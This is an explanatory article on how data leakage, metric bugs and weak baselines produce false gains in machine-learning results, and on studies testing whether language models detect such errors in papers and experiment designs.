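# Do language models suspect an error when a machine-learning result looks too good to be true?

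## How leakage, metric bugs and broken baselines produce false gains

Machine learning fits a computer program, called a model, to examples so that it can make predictions about other cases. Researchers usually support a new method with a number, such as the share of cases the model gets right or its lead over an older method. Occasionally that number is much better than anyone expected. Some of these improvements are real. Others are false gains, which come from a mistake in the experiment and disappear once someone corrects it.

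Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now both read and produce results that look too good to be true. They read them when a user asks for a summary or review of a paper. They produce them as research agents, which use tools to write code, run experiments and report results over many steps. In either role, a model can flag a surprising result, which means saying explicitly that an error may have caused it, or it can accept the result and give a reason for it. Whether a flag is warranted depends on how errors arise and how much they change a score.

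### Why a score on unseen data counts as evidence

A model with enough capacity can memorize its training examples, so a high score on them tells us little about how it will do on new ones. Researchers therefore split their data into three sets. They fit the model on the training set and compare versions of it on the validation set, for instance to choose settings or decide when to stop training. They hold back the test set until the end and use the score on it to estimate how the model will perform on new data from the same source.

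Most claims in machine learning rest on a single estimate of performance from a test set. That estimate is valid only if nothing about the test set influenced the model or the choice between models. The second condition is easy to overlook. A researcher who tries ten versions on the test set and reports the best one has selected partly for luck, even if no test row entered the training data.

Data leakage occurs when a model receives information in training or evaluation that it would not have in real use, which inflates its measured performance. In one form, train-test contamination, the training data includes test examples or near copies of them. For example, a spam filter might be tested on some of the same messages it was trained on.

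A metric bug is an error in the code or definition used to compute a score, so that the score does not measure what it is supposed to. Fetanat (2026), in *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?*, reported one in the study's own scoring program for HumanEval, a set of programming problems. The program defined the function that runs the tests but never called it, so it gave credit for code without testing it. An audit found three more defects. All four could only turn failures into passes, so every affected score was too high.

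A broken baseline is a comparison method that is misconfigured, undertuned or wrongly run, which makes the new method look better than it is. In *AutoTuneBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that speed up the software that runs language models, one piece of optimised code ran 10.6 times faster than a naive starting file but only 2.03 times faster than a fair baseline.

### Eight types of data leakage

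Data leakage has a more developed classification than metric bugs or broken baselines. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) sorts leakage cases found in the scientific literature into eight types.

Four types of leakage come from poor separation of training and test data. The crudest is having *no test set* and reporting the score on the training data. In *joint preprocessing*, the researcher prepares the whole dataset before splitting it. Oversampling, for example, adds copies of rare cases to balance the data. If this happens before the split, copies of the same row can end up in both the training and test sets. *Joint feature selection* means choosing the model's inputs (its features) by how well they match the answers in all rows, including test rows. With hundreds of candidates, some will match the test answers by chance,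 and the selection will keep them. *Duplicates* in the original data can also end up in both sets.

The fifth type is the *illegitimate feature*, an input that stands in for the answer or becomes available only after the prediction must be made. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient took medication for it. No general rule identifies such inputs. Judging whether one is legitimate takes knowledge of the subject, because it depends on what a user of the model would know at the time of prediction.

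In the last three types, the test set does not represent the cases the claim is about, even if the split is clean. *Temporal leakage* occurs when a forecasting model trains on data from later dates than its test data. *Dependence between training and test data* occurs, for example, when both contain tissue images from the same patient but the claim concerns new patients. *Sampling bias* occurs when the test set leaves out part of the population. One study of autism excluded borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. Earlier classifications did not treat sampling bias as leakage, but Kapoor and Narayanan include it because it also creates a spurious link between inputs and outcome and leads to overestimates of performance.

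Their 2023 article drew on 22 reviews from 17 fields, which together identified 294 affected papers. They also keep a running list online, Princeton University's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, which in May 2024 covered 41 reviews, 30 fields and 648 papers. Neither count gives an error rate, because the authors collected reviews that had already found problems. They consider the 2023 figure a lower bound, since most reviewers read the papers without checking the code. The share of faulty papers also varies widely between reviews. It was 156 of 171 in one review of legal prediction and 18 of 122 in one of neuroimaging.

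Leakage is harder to check for in research that uses language models, because developers often do not disclose what their models trained on. In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security and judged leakage present or likely in 47 of them, about 65%. They rated it only "likely" in 27 of the 47, typically because the test data had been online before the model's training ended. Such suspicions can be wrong. When the team asked seven language models to complete commit messages and functions from one well-known public dataset, none reproduced any of them.

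### The civil-war case

Political scientists try to predict civil wars from data such as national income, poverty and form of government. For decades they used logistic regression, a simple statistical model that gives each input one weight. Several later papers reported that complex models did far better. Kapoor and Narayanan examined the 12 papers that tested their predictions on separate data and shared complete code and data. They found errors in four, the only four that claimed complex models did better.

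In their 2022 preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan traced each error to its source. Muchlinski and colleagues (2016) used a test set in which more than 95% of the values were missing, and 70 of the 90 variables were empty in every row. They filled the gaps with a program that worked on training and test data together and used the outcome, war or peace, as an input, so the filled-in values contained information about the outcome. These values also fell into narrow ranges, which a random forest (a model that combines many decision trees) can pick out but a logistic regression cannot. Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) and Wang (2019) then reused the filled-in training data. Kaufman and colleagues (2019) instead gave their models inputs that encode the outcome, such as the number of civil wars in progress.

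The table shows what remained after correction. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Study | Measure | Complex model, as reported | Complex model, corrected | Best logistic regression, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues | AUC | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood | AUC | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
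| Wang | AUC | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Kaufman and colleagues | Accuracy | 0.990 | 0.974 | 0.972 |

Kaufman and colleagues also used a weak baseline. They compared their models with the rule "always predict peace", which is right 86.1% of the time. The rule "predict whatever happened last year" is right 97.5% of the time, and none of the corrected models beat it.

These four papers come from one small field, so they cannot show how often a surprising advantage is false elsewhere. According to the preprint, nobody could have caught any of the four errors by reading the papers. The evidence was in the code and the data, and the article did not mention the missing values in the first test set. A person or language model with only the text had little to go on except the size of the claimed improvement.

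### Metric bugs and broken baselines in published results

Metric bugs can mislead a whole line of research. *A Re-evaluation of Knowledge Graph Completion Methods* (Sun, Vashishth and colleagues, 2019) studied systems that fill in missing facts in a database. Such a system scores every candidate answer, and the metric rewards it for ranking the correct one near the top. When the correct answer tied with other candidates, the evaluation code behind several recent methods ranked it first. Under that rule, a model that gives every candidate the same score gets a perfect result, even though its scores don't distinguish the correct answer from the others.

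Ties were common. In one example, 8,520 of 14,541 wrong candidates had the same score as the right one because most of the network's internal units had gone to zero. The reported result for one method, CapsE, was 0.523, 61% higher than the 0.325 for an older method. When Sun and colleagues placed the correct answer at random among the ties, CapsE fell to 0.150, while the older method barely changed, at 0.324.

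A metric can also distort a comparison when no single program is plainly wrong. *MassSpecGym in the Wild* (2026) examines a benchmark for identifying molecules. Research groups had used different settings to compute a metric they called by the same name, and those differences were enough to change the ranking of methods even when every prediction stayed the same.

Weak baselines are easier to produce, since researchers only have to work harder on their own method than on its rival. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a baseline as an experimental control, and a fair one is tuned at least as much as the method under test. Published comparisons often fall short of this standard. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (2026) compares published results in one subfield and finds that 67.1% of papers give at least one method a score significantly below what another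 paper had already recorded for it. The conclusions of those papers may still be right, because an underrated rival may lose even when scored correctly. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes an audit in which McGreivy and Hakim examined 76 papers claiming that machine learning solves a class of physics equations faster than standard numerical methods. In 60 of them, the figures for the standard methods were too low.

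An untuned baseline can greatly inflate a gain. *When Tabular Foundation Models Transfer Across Modalities* (2026) corrects its own earlier analysis, which had shown gains of about 41 percentage points on three datasets over an untuned baseline. On one audio dataset, the untuned baseline scored 0.55, a tuned one about 0.90 and the new method about 0.97, so tuning the baseline reduced the lead from about 42 points to about 7.

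### How much leakage adds to a score

Simple arithmetic gives a first idea. Suppose a model has memorised a quarter of the test rows during training and answers all of those correctly, and that its honest accuracy on the remaining rows is 80%. Its measured accuracy is then

0.25 + 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.85.

If a model has memorised a share *f* of the test rows and its accuracy without the leak is *a*, its measured accuracy is *f* + (1 − *f*)*a*, so the leak adds *f*(1 − *a*). The gain is smaller when the model is already accurate. Memorising a quarter of the test set adds 12.5 points to a model that is otherwise right half the time, 5 points to one that is right 80% of the time, and 1.25 points to one that is right 95% of the time.

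Real models memorise imperfectly, and most types of leakage do not involve memorised rows, so the size of the false gains has to be measured in experiments. In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, Sharma (2026) ran 600 paired comparisons on eight tabular datasets with three families of model. Each pair used the same data, split and model, with and without a given leak.

| Leak | Mean change in AUC (points) | Lowest and highest dataset |
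|---|---|---|
| Target encoding on all rows | +2.42 | +0.01 to +9.79 |
| Feature selection on all rows | +1.93 | 0.00 to +5.11 |
| Copies of 20% of test rows in training data | +1.52 | −0.02 to +4.82 |
| Scaling on all rows | −0.01 | −0.17 to +0.06 |
| Filling gaps with medians from all rows | −0.11 | −0.65 to +0.14 |

Target encoding replaces a category, such as a postcode, with the average outcome in that category. If the average includes test rows, each test row's own answer contributes to its input, and it contributes more when the category is smaller. In a separate run with logistic regression, this leak inflated the score by 5.87 points with about two rows per category and by 0.61 points with fifty. Scaling and median filling, the harmless entries in the table, use the test rows' inputs but not their answers.

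The false gain also depends on the type of model. Copied test rows added 2.55 points to random forests, which can isolate single cases, and 0.65 to logistic regression. Sharma did not test temporal leakage, dependence between rows or illegitimate features. Sharma also artificially added the target-encoded category and the extra inputs for feature selection.

Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, found a similar ordering on far more data, 2,047 tabular datasets. Preparing training and test data together raised AUC by no more than half a point. Choosing the best of ten model configurations by their test scores raised it by 4.0 points on average, and reporting the best of ten random seeds (the starting numbers for a model's random choices) by 4.5. Temporal leakage raised it by an average of 2.3 points on datasets with real dates. The effects were largest on small datasets, where oversampling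 before the split added 24.7 points with 50 rows, compared with 6.9 with 2,000.

Filling in missing values had a near-zero effect in Sharma's test, but it accounted for the drop from 0.94 to 0.64 in the civil-war case. Sharma removed 20% of the values and replaced them with medians, without using the outcome. Muchlinski and colleagues were missing 95% of the values in their test set and used the outcome to help fill them in. Leaks of the same name can therefore differ widely in size.

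The effects of leakage also varied widely within a single brain-imaging study. In *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) predicted three traits from brain scans and measured success as the correlation between predicted and true values. Selecting features using the training and test data together raised the correlation for attention problems from 0.01 to 0.48, but raised the correlation for age by only 0.03, from 0.80. Placing members of the same family in both the training and test sets barely changed the scores. Another form of leakage, removing the influence of background variables from both sets together, lowered them.

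When test examples enter the training data, the effect grows with their number. Evertz and colleagues trained a code model to detect security flaws in three datasets, adding increasing shares of the test set to its training data. With 20% of the test set leaked, the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed flaws and false detections, rose by 0.08 to 0.11. It kept rising almost linearly as more of the test set was leaked. The formula above predicts a linear rise in accuracy, and F1 follows that pattern only roughly.

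Illegitimate features can produce the most dramatic scores. *A Reproducible Benchmark for Leakage-Resistant Machine Learning on Multi-Site Brain Connectivity Graphs* (Ubaida, Haider and colleagues, 2026) examines an autism classifier with a reported balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on people with and without the diagnosis) of 0.999. Two of its data sources were questionnaires whose "autism" label was set by a cut-off on the sum of the ten answers, and the classifier received those answers as input. Removing the questionnaires lowered balanced accuracy by 0.362. A leak in the same pipeline's correction for differences between scanners had inflated it by 0.013. After all repairs, the score was 0.632.

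A score of 0.999 for a hard diagnosis invites suspicion, but most of the inflation in these experiments would not. An extra two points of AUC looks like ordinary progress, and Ubaida and colleagues note that it is larger than the differences researchers routinely report between competing designs in the autism literature. A near-perfect score also doesn't prove an error, since Sharma's models reached an AUC of 0.997 on a wine dataset with no leak. Tests that distinguish real gains from false ones therefore have to use other evidence as well as the score.

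An error can inflate a score without producing a visible gain. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compares ways to get better answers from language models. In one method, the model writes several answers and then selects one. The scoring code ignored the selection and took a majority vote, which inflated the method's score by 8 to 17 points. The correct score was so low that the inflated one only matched the baseline, so it didn't look unusual. The authors noticed the bug when they computed the accuracy of the selection step separately and saw that the method's figure in their main table matched the majority vote to the decimal place in all four settings.

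## When a surprising gain is evidence of an error

The size of a gain should change a careful researcher's estimate of the probability that an error caused it, but cannot prove whether one did. How much the estimate should change depends on how common errors are and how often a sound experiment produces a gain that large.

### The odds calculation

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. It is easiest to use here in terms of odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. If 10% of pipelines (the code that leads from raw data to a final score) contain a serious error, the odds of an error are 10 to 90, or 1 to 9. After a researcher sees the gain,

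odds of an error = prior odds × P(gain | error) / P(gain | no error).

The prior odds are the odds of an error before the result came in. P(gain | error) is the probability that a faulty pipeline produces such a gain, and P(gain | no error) is the same probability for a sound pipeline.

Suppose 10% of pipelines are faulty, and a ten-point gain appears in 40% of faulty pipelines and 2% of sound ones, making it 20 times as common in faulty pipelines. Out of 1,000 pipelines, 100 are faulty and 40 of them show the gain, while 900 are sound and 18 of them show it. The probability that a pipeline showing the gain is faulty is therefore 40 out of 58, or about 69%.

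These inputs are invented, and the answer is sensitive to all three:

| Setting | Prior | P(gain given error) | P(gain given no error) | Probability of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 10% | 40% | 2% | 69% |
| Errors are rarer | 2% | 40% | 2% | 29% |
| Real ten-point gains are common | 10% | 40% | 20% | 18% |
| Most errors add only a few points | 10% | 10% | 2% | 36% |

The last row may be closer to practice than the first, since most of the leaks that Sharma and Roth tested added fewer than five points on average. An error's effect can also depend on the amount of data. Roth found that the inflation from reporting the best random seed disappeared once a dataset had about 5,000 rows, so it could explain a four-point gain on a small dataset but not on a large one.

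Luck also produces gains in pipelines that have no errors, and the usual error bars understate how often. Roth checked 95% confidence intervals from cross-validation, which splits the data several ways and averages the scores. The intervals computed in the usual way contained the value they were meant to cover only 55% of the time.

An unremarkable score is weak evidence that a pipeline is sound. In the starting example, the absence of a ten-point gain lowers the probability of an error only from 10% to about 6%. Because 60% of faulty pipelines show no such gain, someone who checks only surprising results will miss most of the errors.

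Finding a plausible reason for a gain after seeing it barely changes the odds that the gain is real, because people can usually find one either way. A reason is stronger evidence if it leads to a further prediction that would fail if the gain were false.

The prior probability of a serious error is hard to estimate. The Princeton University survey cannot be used for this because it covers only reviews that found problems. Reiter's *Do a sanity check on your experiments* describes a project that tried to reproduce experiments from five papers and found code bugs, reporting errors or similar problems in all five. Many such mistakes do not inflate a score, so the formula should use the rate of serious errors, which is lower than the rate of all mistakes.

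### Whether language models know what result to expect

To infer an error from a surprising gain, a language model must know what scores are normal for the task, how much a given change usually helps, and how often pipelines are faulty. Several studies are relevant to the first two because they ask models to predict the results of machine-learning experiments.

*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen et al., 2025) tested whether language models could predict which of two competing research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks, given a description of each. Leading models of the time, such as o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did no better than guessing, even when they could retrieve related papers.

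Newer models have done better on a related task. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, gave five recent models a working solution to a past data-science competition, its score, a proposed change and the edited code, and asked them to predict the new score. Across 269 changes on eight tasks, the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the direction of the change correctly 82% of the time. Its R², the share of variation that predictions and outcomes have in common, was 0.49. The weakest model, Kimi K3, scored 69% and 0.13. Results also varied by task. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 on classifying toxic comments and 0.39 on identifying dog breeds.

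All five models underestimated large changes. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted an improvement of about 1.2 on average. Any forecaster who is unsure and hedges sensibly will do the same, so this is not clear evidence of bias. The published figures also imply that, for a given prediction by Opus 5.5, the actual change averaged about 0.8 times the predicted one (the R² of 0.49 divided by the fitted slope of 0.61). Besides a best guess, the odds calculation needs the chance that a sound experiment's result falls far from that guess, but Bansal and colleagues asked for only a single number.

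One of their examples shows that an accurate forecast can even remove the reason for suspicion. The task was to predict which requests for free pizza on an online forum would succeed. Claude Fable 5.1 proposed a new input showing whether the giver's username was known. A request has no giver until it succeeds, so this input seems illegitimate. It raised the score by 2.75 standard deviations, and Opus 5.5 had predicted a gain of 2.96. A model that expects the inflated score won't be surprised by it, so it would also have to check whether the input would be available at the time of prediction.

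*Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models know the normal course of training. Eleven models saw the first fifth of the curve from a real training run, along with the run's settings, description and code, and had to predict the rest. The test used 682 runs and a skill score on which 0 means no better than repeating the last value and 1 is perfect. On smooth curves of training loss (the error that training reduces), the best language model scored 0.66 and the best curve-fitting program 0.62. On the noisier reward curves of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error, they scored 0.43 and 0.13 respectively. No method reliably predicted which runs would fail.

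Adding related runs to the prompt cut the error on loss curves by 39%. This suggests that giving the model the scores of comparable experiments, instead of relying on its memory, could help in judging a surprising result.

Models can also learn from such records. Zhao and colleagues trained a small open model on public runs, and it matched the best language model on loss curves. *MLE-World* (2026) reports that a model trained on past experiments predicted the outcomes of machine-learning programs better than two much larger models that were only prompted. Mule and colleagues found that small models trained to compare research ideas matched or outperformed frontier models (*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, 2026).

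In *TasteVal* (2026), a test of research judgement in AI systems and human experts, models predicted the validation scores of experiments. Their error was halfway between that of a simple rule based on the last score and the minimum that any forecaster could achieve.

Current models therefore have useful but uneven knowledge of what result to expect. None of these studies tested how well models estimate the prior probability that an experiment contains an error.

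### Warning signs

Much of the practical advice on spotting leakage comes from people who entered prediction contests. *Leakage in data mining* (Kaufman et al., 2012), a standard reference, presents ways to detect leakage when the analyst did not control data collection.

Two of its authors, Rosset and Perlich, had already described their methods with colleagues in *Medical Data Mining* (2009), an account of two medical contests that their team won in 2008. They recommend exploring the data with few preconceptions, comparing the score with what a reasonable model should achieve, and testing the model early in conditions close to real use. They would investigate a score far below expectation as well as one far above it.

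A near-perfect score on a hard task suggests an error, because most hard tasks involve some uncertainty that the inputs cannot remove. When a student showed Reiter a simple model with 100% accuracy on a difficult task, Reiter's first guess was contamination. Ghani, Walsh and Wang note in *Top 10 ways your Machine Learning models may have leakage* (2020) that an input that stands in for the answer is often easy to spot because the score is perfect. An input that only approximates the answer improves the score less and is harder to notice.

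Results can also be suspiciously good in only part of the data, while the overall score looks normal. In the Data Skeptic podcast interview *Predictive Models on Random Data*, Claudia Perlich recalled a model that predicted a chance above 90% of clicking on an advertisement for about 5% of people. She considered such certainty about human behaviour impossible. Jacobs (2026) proves in *A prior-free blind detection of information leakage from model predictions* that if chance plays a part in the outcome, no legitimate model can keep producing a top-ranked group in which every case is positive.

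**A score above a known ceiling.** Jacobs also proves that some leaks can't be detected from predictions and outcomes alone, because the leaking model's predictions look just like those of a legitimately better model. Detecting these leaks requires an outside estimate of the best achievable score. For stock-market prediction, Perlich would suspect any AUC above 0.55, a figure that would be poor on many other tasks. *Data Leakage Defined*, from the course text LeDataSciFi, suggests using the best known results for the problem. A score above those results is weaker evidence of an error, because a real advance would also exceed them, whereas better methods can't raise a limit set by randomness in the outcome itself.

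**Test scores at or above training scores.** Training fits a model to the training examples, so the model usually does at least slightly better on them than on new ones. DataRobot's *Data Science Fails* describes a published neural network that beat specialised models at predicting earthquakes without using any physics or geology. Rajiv Shah, a data scientist, became suspicious, reran the analysis and found that the model scored higher on the test data than on the training data. That pattern can mean that the test set is unusually easy or that the program scores the two sets differently. It can also have harmless causes, such as luck with a small test set or techniques that deliberately handicap the model during training but not during testing.

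**One feature dominates the prediction.** Difficult outcomes rarely depend on a single recorded fact, so a dominant input may be a copy or consequence of the answer. In one of the 2008 contests, on breast cancer, the dominant input was the patient's identification number. Among 254 patients with numbers below 20,000, 36% had cancer, compared with under 2% in the two higher ranges. Rosset and colleagues suspected that the organisers had combined data from institutions that treated cancer and institutions that screened healthy people. The organisers later said they had combined data from different time periods to get more positive cases.

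In the other contest, participants had to identify hospital records of patients with pneumonia. The AUC jumped from 0.80 to 0.88 after a small change, which was to treat the number of diagnosis codes as a set of categories instead of a quantity. The organisers had deleted the pneumonia codes to hide the answer, so a record marked as medical but with no codes left was certain to be a pneumonia case. Treating zero codes as its own category let the model pick out these records.

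Results that match too closely are also suspicious. Reiter describes two systems whose identical performance turned out to come from a bug in preparing their outputs for evaluation.

### Tests that separate the explanations

A warning sign is a reason to test. Each of the following tests addresses some explanations and leaves others open.

| Test | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
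| Shuffle the labels and rerun everything | A pipeline that scores well with nothing to learn | Illegitimate features whose values stay fixed |
| Split by person or by date | Related rows in both sets, or training on the future | Inputs filled in after the event |
| Search for duplicates across the split | Train-test contamination | Copies altered enough to escape the matching rule |
| Remove the strongest feature | A gain that depends on one input | Other inputs with the same information |
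| Recompute the metric with separate code | Metric bugs | Leakage, which is already in the predictions |
| Rerun and tune the baseline | Broken baselines | Leakage that affects both methods |

*PRAISE* (2026), a guide for scientists who do not program, recommends shuffling the labels and retraining the model when scores are higher than expected. Shuffling assigns the correct answers to cases at random, which destroys any real relationship between inputs and answers, so the retrained model's AUC should fall to about 0.5. If it stays well above that, information about the answers is still reaching the model or the evaluation is faulty.

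Shuffling the labels can miss a leak unless it is done before every step that uses them. Korkmaz (2026), in *bioLeak*, built an artificial dataset of 40 people with three measurements each, in which a model without leakage reached an AUC of 0.54. Adding an input equal to each person's average outcome raised the AUC to 0.92. If someone shuffled the labels but left that input unchanged, the AUC would fall towards 0.5 and the pipeline would seem sound. If they recalculated the input from the shuffled labels, the AUC would stay high and reveal the leak.

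The same applies to choosing between models. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) reports that, on one dataset, repeating model selection after every shuffle raised the average score on the shuffled labels by 0.044. A comparison that leaves out this step makes the real score look more exceptional than it is. The paper also notes that a clean result does not prove that there is no leakage.

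Splitting data by person or date tests whether a result holds for new people or later dates. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, point out that 600 segments of brain recordings from 30 people are only 30 independent cases if the claim concerns new people. Repeating a random split many times can give a stable but wrong score, because the same people appear in both the training and test data each time. If the score drops under a split by person, the original result may still hold for people in the training data, but it does not support a claim about new people.

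Splitting by date needs similar care. Ghani and colleagues warn that an event may take weeks or a year to appear in a database, so an input dated before the prediction can still have been unavailable when the prediction was due. Rosset and colleagues require every input to have the value observed at the moment of prediction, with no later updates.

The result of a duplicate search depends on how the program represents the rows and how similar two rows must be to count as a match. Rescoring the model without the matched rows shows whether they caused the gain.

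Removing the strongest feature can lower a model's score sharply whether or not that feature is legitimate, so a large drop only identifies which input to investigate. Someone then has to find out when and how that input was recorded. A small drop does not rule out leakage either. Perlich believed that the breast-cancer model could partly infer where an image came from even without the patient number, because each scanner produced its own shades of grey. In the pneumonia contest, the team reached an AUC of 0.88 with and without an explicit leakage feature, and concluded that their automatically built features had probably captured the leak.

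*Recomputing the metric* works best when the new code starts from the saved predictions and shares no code with the original program. It also helps to score deliberately worthless predictions. For example, giving every candidate answer the same score would have immediately exposed the faulty ranking rule for knowledge graphs. *Rerunning the baseline* with as much tuning as the new method received shows how much of the lead remains.

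The odds formula also shows how much a clean test should lower the probability of an error. Suppose that probability is 69% and a search for duplicates finds none. If duplicates cause a quarter of serious errors and the search passes 98% of sound pipelines, the probability falls only to about 63%. Passing a set of tests that together catch 90% of serious errors and pass 95% of sound pipelines would lower it from 69% to about 19%.

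## Models asked to find flaws in other people's papers and experiment designs

Researchers usually test whether a language model can recognise errors in someone else's work by giving it a paper or an experiment plan and asking what is wrong with it. Because the question implies that there may be a flaw, a good score shows that the model can detect flaws when asked, which is easier than becoming suspicious while doing something else, such as writing a summary.

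### Six models and one leaking paper

*Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?* (Varga, 2026) tests models on a published result that looks too good. In 2021, Liu and Szirányi described a system that lets a rescue drone recognise human gestures. They filmed six members of their laboratory making ten gestures. Software reduced each video frame to the positions of 18 joints, and a neural network learned to name the gesture. Liu and Szirányi trained the network on 90% of the data and tested it on the other 10%, and they reported an accuracy of 99.47% on the training data and 99.09% on the test data.

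Varga's diagnosis is that the same people appeared in both the training and test sets. A random split of the pooled frames would almost certainly put each of the six people in both. Neighbouring video frames are also nearly identical, so many test frames would have a near copy in the training data. The network could then score well by learning each person's proportions and habits of movement, which wouldn't help it with a stranger. Liu and Szirányi's sentence describing the split gives only percentages. Their test set was 10% of the data, and holding out even one of the six people would take about 17%, so the test set probably did not consist of whole people.

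Varga gave the paper to GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.0 Pro, Kimi 2.5, DeepSeek-V3 and GLM-5, with the same instruction and no other context. All six concluded that the evaluation suffered from leakage or a serious risk of it, and gave the shared participants as the main reason. They also pointed out that training and test accuracy stayed close throughout training, and that the confusion matrix, a table of how often the network mistook one gesture for another, showed almost no mistakes.

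Two of the models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5, compared the score with an expected range, as the odds calculation requires. Both wrote that such systems typically reach 70% to 90% on people whose data was not used in training. Neither cited a source, and GLM-5 gave a different range, 75% to 92%, later in the same answer.

The answers were less reliable on other points. Liu and Szirányi stated in their paper that they kept the version of the network with the highest test accuracy, which is a second leak, but only GLM-5's answer mentioned it. The answers also differed on the size of the dataset. DeepSeek-V3 added up the published counts correctly and got 9,869 samples, while Kimi 2.5 gave 8,869 and GLM-5 about 9,669.

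Six correct diagnoses out of six are weak evidence that the models would have been suspicious without help. Varga asked them whether the procedure was free from data leakage and directed them to the evaluation protocol, the confusion matrix and the learning curves, which contained the evidence. DeepSeek-V3 included its reasoning in its answer. It considered that the gestures might simply be easy to tell apart, then returned to the question and wrote, "We need to argue that it is not free".

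Varga tested the models on only one paper, a limitation Varga acknowledges. The test also included no sound paper for comparison, so a model that diagnoses leakage in everything would have done just as well. The models' agreement is weaker evidence than six separate confirmations would be, because they all answered the same question about the same text. The leak remains an inference. Varga did not retrain the network with a split by person, so the size of the false gain is unknown.

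### Choosing between a sound design and a flawed copy

*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark that includes the comparison Varga's test lacked. Each item pairs a plan for a machine-learning experiment with a copy that contains one deliberate flaw. The model has to choose the sounder of the two, so it gains nothing by objecting to everything.

Ebadian and colleagues started from papers that three leading conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, had selected for talks or special notice between 2024 and 2026. They built the pairs in four steps, using language models throughout:

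1. A model extracted an important experiment from the paper as a list of facts about its data, procedure, metrics and controls. It marked anything the paper left open as unspecified.
2. After checks against the paper, it rewrote the list as a plan, typically about 1,050 words long.
3. A model proposed one flaw, aimed at a specific part of the method, and edited the plan to introduce it. The median edit changed 2% of the text, or about 20 words.
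4. Further checks removed unsuitable pairs. In some, the edit matched something the researchers had really done, or both versions described the same experiment. In others, a reader would have needed the original paper to find the flaw, or odd wording gave the flawed version away.

The team then removed the pairs that a group of models had already solved, which left 1,858 pairs from 981 papers.

Each model evaluated every pair twice, once with the sound design first and once with it second. It earned credit for a pair only if it chose the sound design both times, so random guessing scores 25%. A model that always picks the first design would score 50% if each answer counted separately, but zero under this rule.

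Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Claude Fable 5 scored 79.6% on the 1,714 pairs it answered in both orders, or 73.5% if its refusals count as errors. The order of the two designs mattered much more for an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. It was right in about 66% of single comparisons, but it was right in both orders on only 43% of the pairs. On 871 pairs (47%), it chose the sound design in one order and the flawed design in the other.

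These scores mean little unless the planted flaws are real, so 92 people with graduate-level training in machine learning reviewed 210 pairs, one reviewer per pair. Reviewers first chose a design without knowing which one was flawed, then saw the answer and judged whether the flaw was real and serious enough to matter. They accepted 166 pairs. The sample deliberately included many pairs that strong models had failed, so Ebadian and colleagues adjusted for this and estimated that 86% of the whole benchmark is valid, with a 95% interval from 81% to 91%.

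Reviewers accepted 66% of the pairs that three strong models had all failed, compared with 93% of those that at least two had solved. Most of the rejected pairs did contain a change in method, but the reviewers saw it as a defensible alternative or a trade-off. Some of the models' errors are therefore disagreements about the right answer. If all the invalid pairs were among Opus 5's errors, its accuracy on the valid ones would be about 91% (77.9 divided by 0.86). This is an upper limit, because reviewers also rejected a few pairs that the strong models had solved.

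The reviewers picked the sound design in only 59% of cases before they saw the answer, which suggests that many of the flaws are hard to see even for trained people looking for them. The 59% is not a fair estimate of human performance, because the sample was unusually hard and reviewers could answer "unclear".

### Leakage, unfair comparisons and wrong measurements

Ebadian and colleagues sorted the flaws into eight categories, three of which overlap with the causes of false gains: *data leakage*, *unfair comparison* and *measurement mismatch*. In an unfair comparison, one method gets an advantage such as more tuning, which is a common cause of broken baselines. In a measurement mismatch, the metric, baseline or reference point does not fit the claim. This includes badly defined metrics but not programming errors, which a written plan can't reveal.

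Ebadian and colleagues published accuracy for these categories only as a chart, without exact numbers. They report that stronger models generally did better in every category, though the pattern was less regular among the very best. The overall score of 77.9% does not measure how often models detect leakage, because leakage accounts for only 2.8% of the items, or about 52 pairs. Even an exact score on so few pairs would be imprecise, since the 95% interval around a score of 78% would extend about 11 points in each direction.

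The remaining leaks may also be unusually hard to detect, because the difficulty filter would have removed those that models recognised easily. Leakage is among the best-known errors in machine learning. In the practice example for the human reviewers, the flawed design tunes its settings on the test set, and a strong model would probably identify such an obvious flaw in both orders. If the filter removed many leaks like this one, the benchmark underestimates how well models detect leakage. Ebadian and colleagues do not report what share of the flaws were leaks before filtering, so it is also possible that the model planting the flaws seldom planted leaks.

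### Why models chose the flawed design

Models often chose a flawed design even though they could identify the flaw. Ebadian and colleagues examined 8,781 cases in which one of 19 models picked the sound design when a pair was shown in one order, but the flawed design when the order was reversed. Claude Opus 4.7 compared the reasoning behind each correct answer with a description of the planted flaw. It judged that the reasoning identified the exact flaw, including why it mattered, in 85.5% of all cases and in 92.0% of those from Opus 4.6.

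Models that were right in only one order were usually right when the sound design came first. Ebadian and colleagues have no clear explanation for this, but they suspect that reading the flawed design first affects how a model judges the sound one. Even in their correct answers, several models wrote longer reasoning and reported less confidence when the sound design came second.

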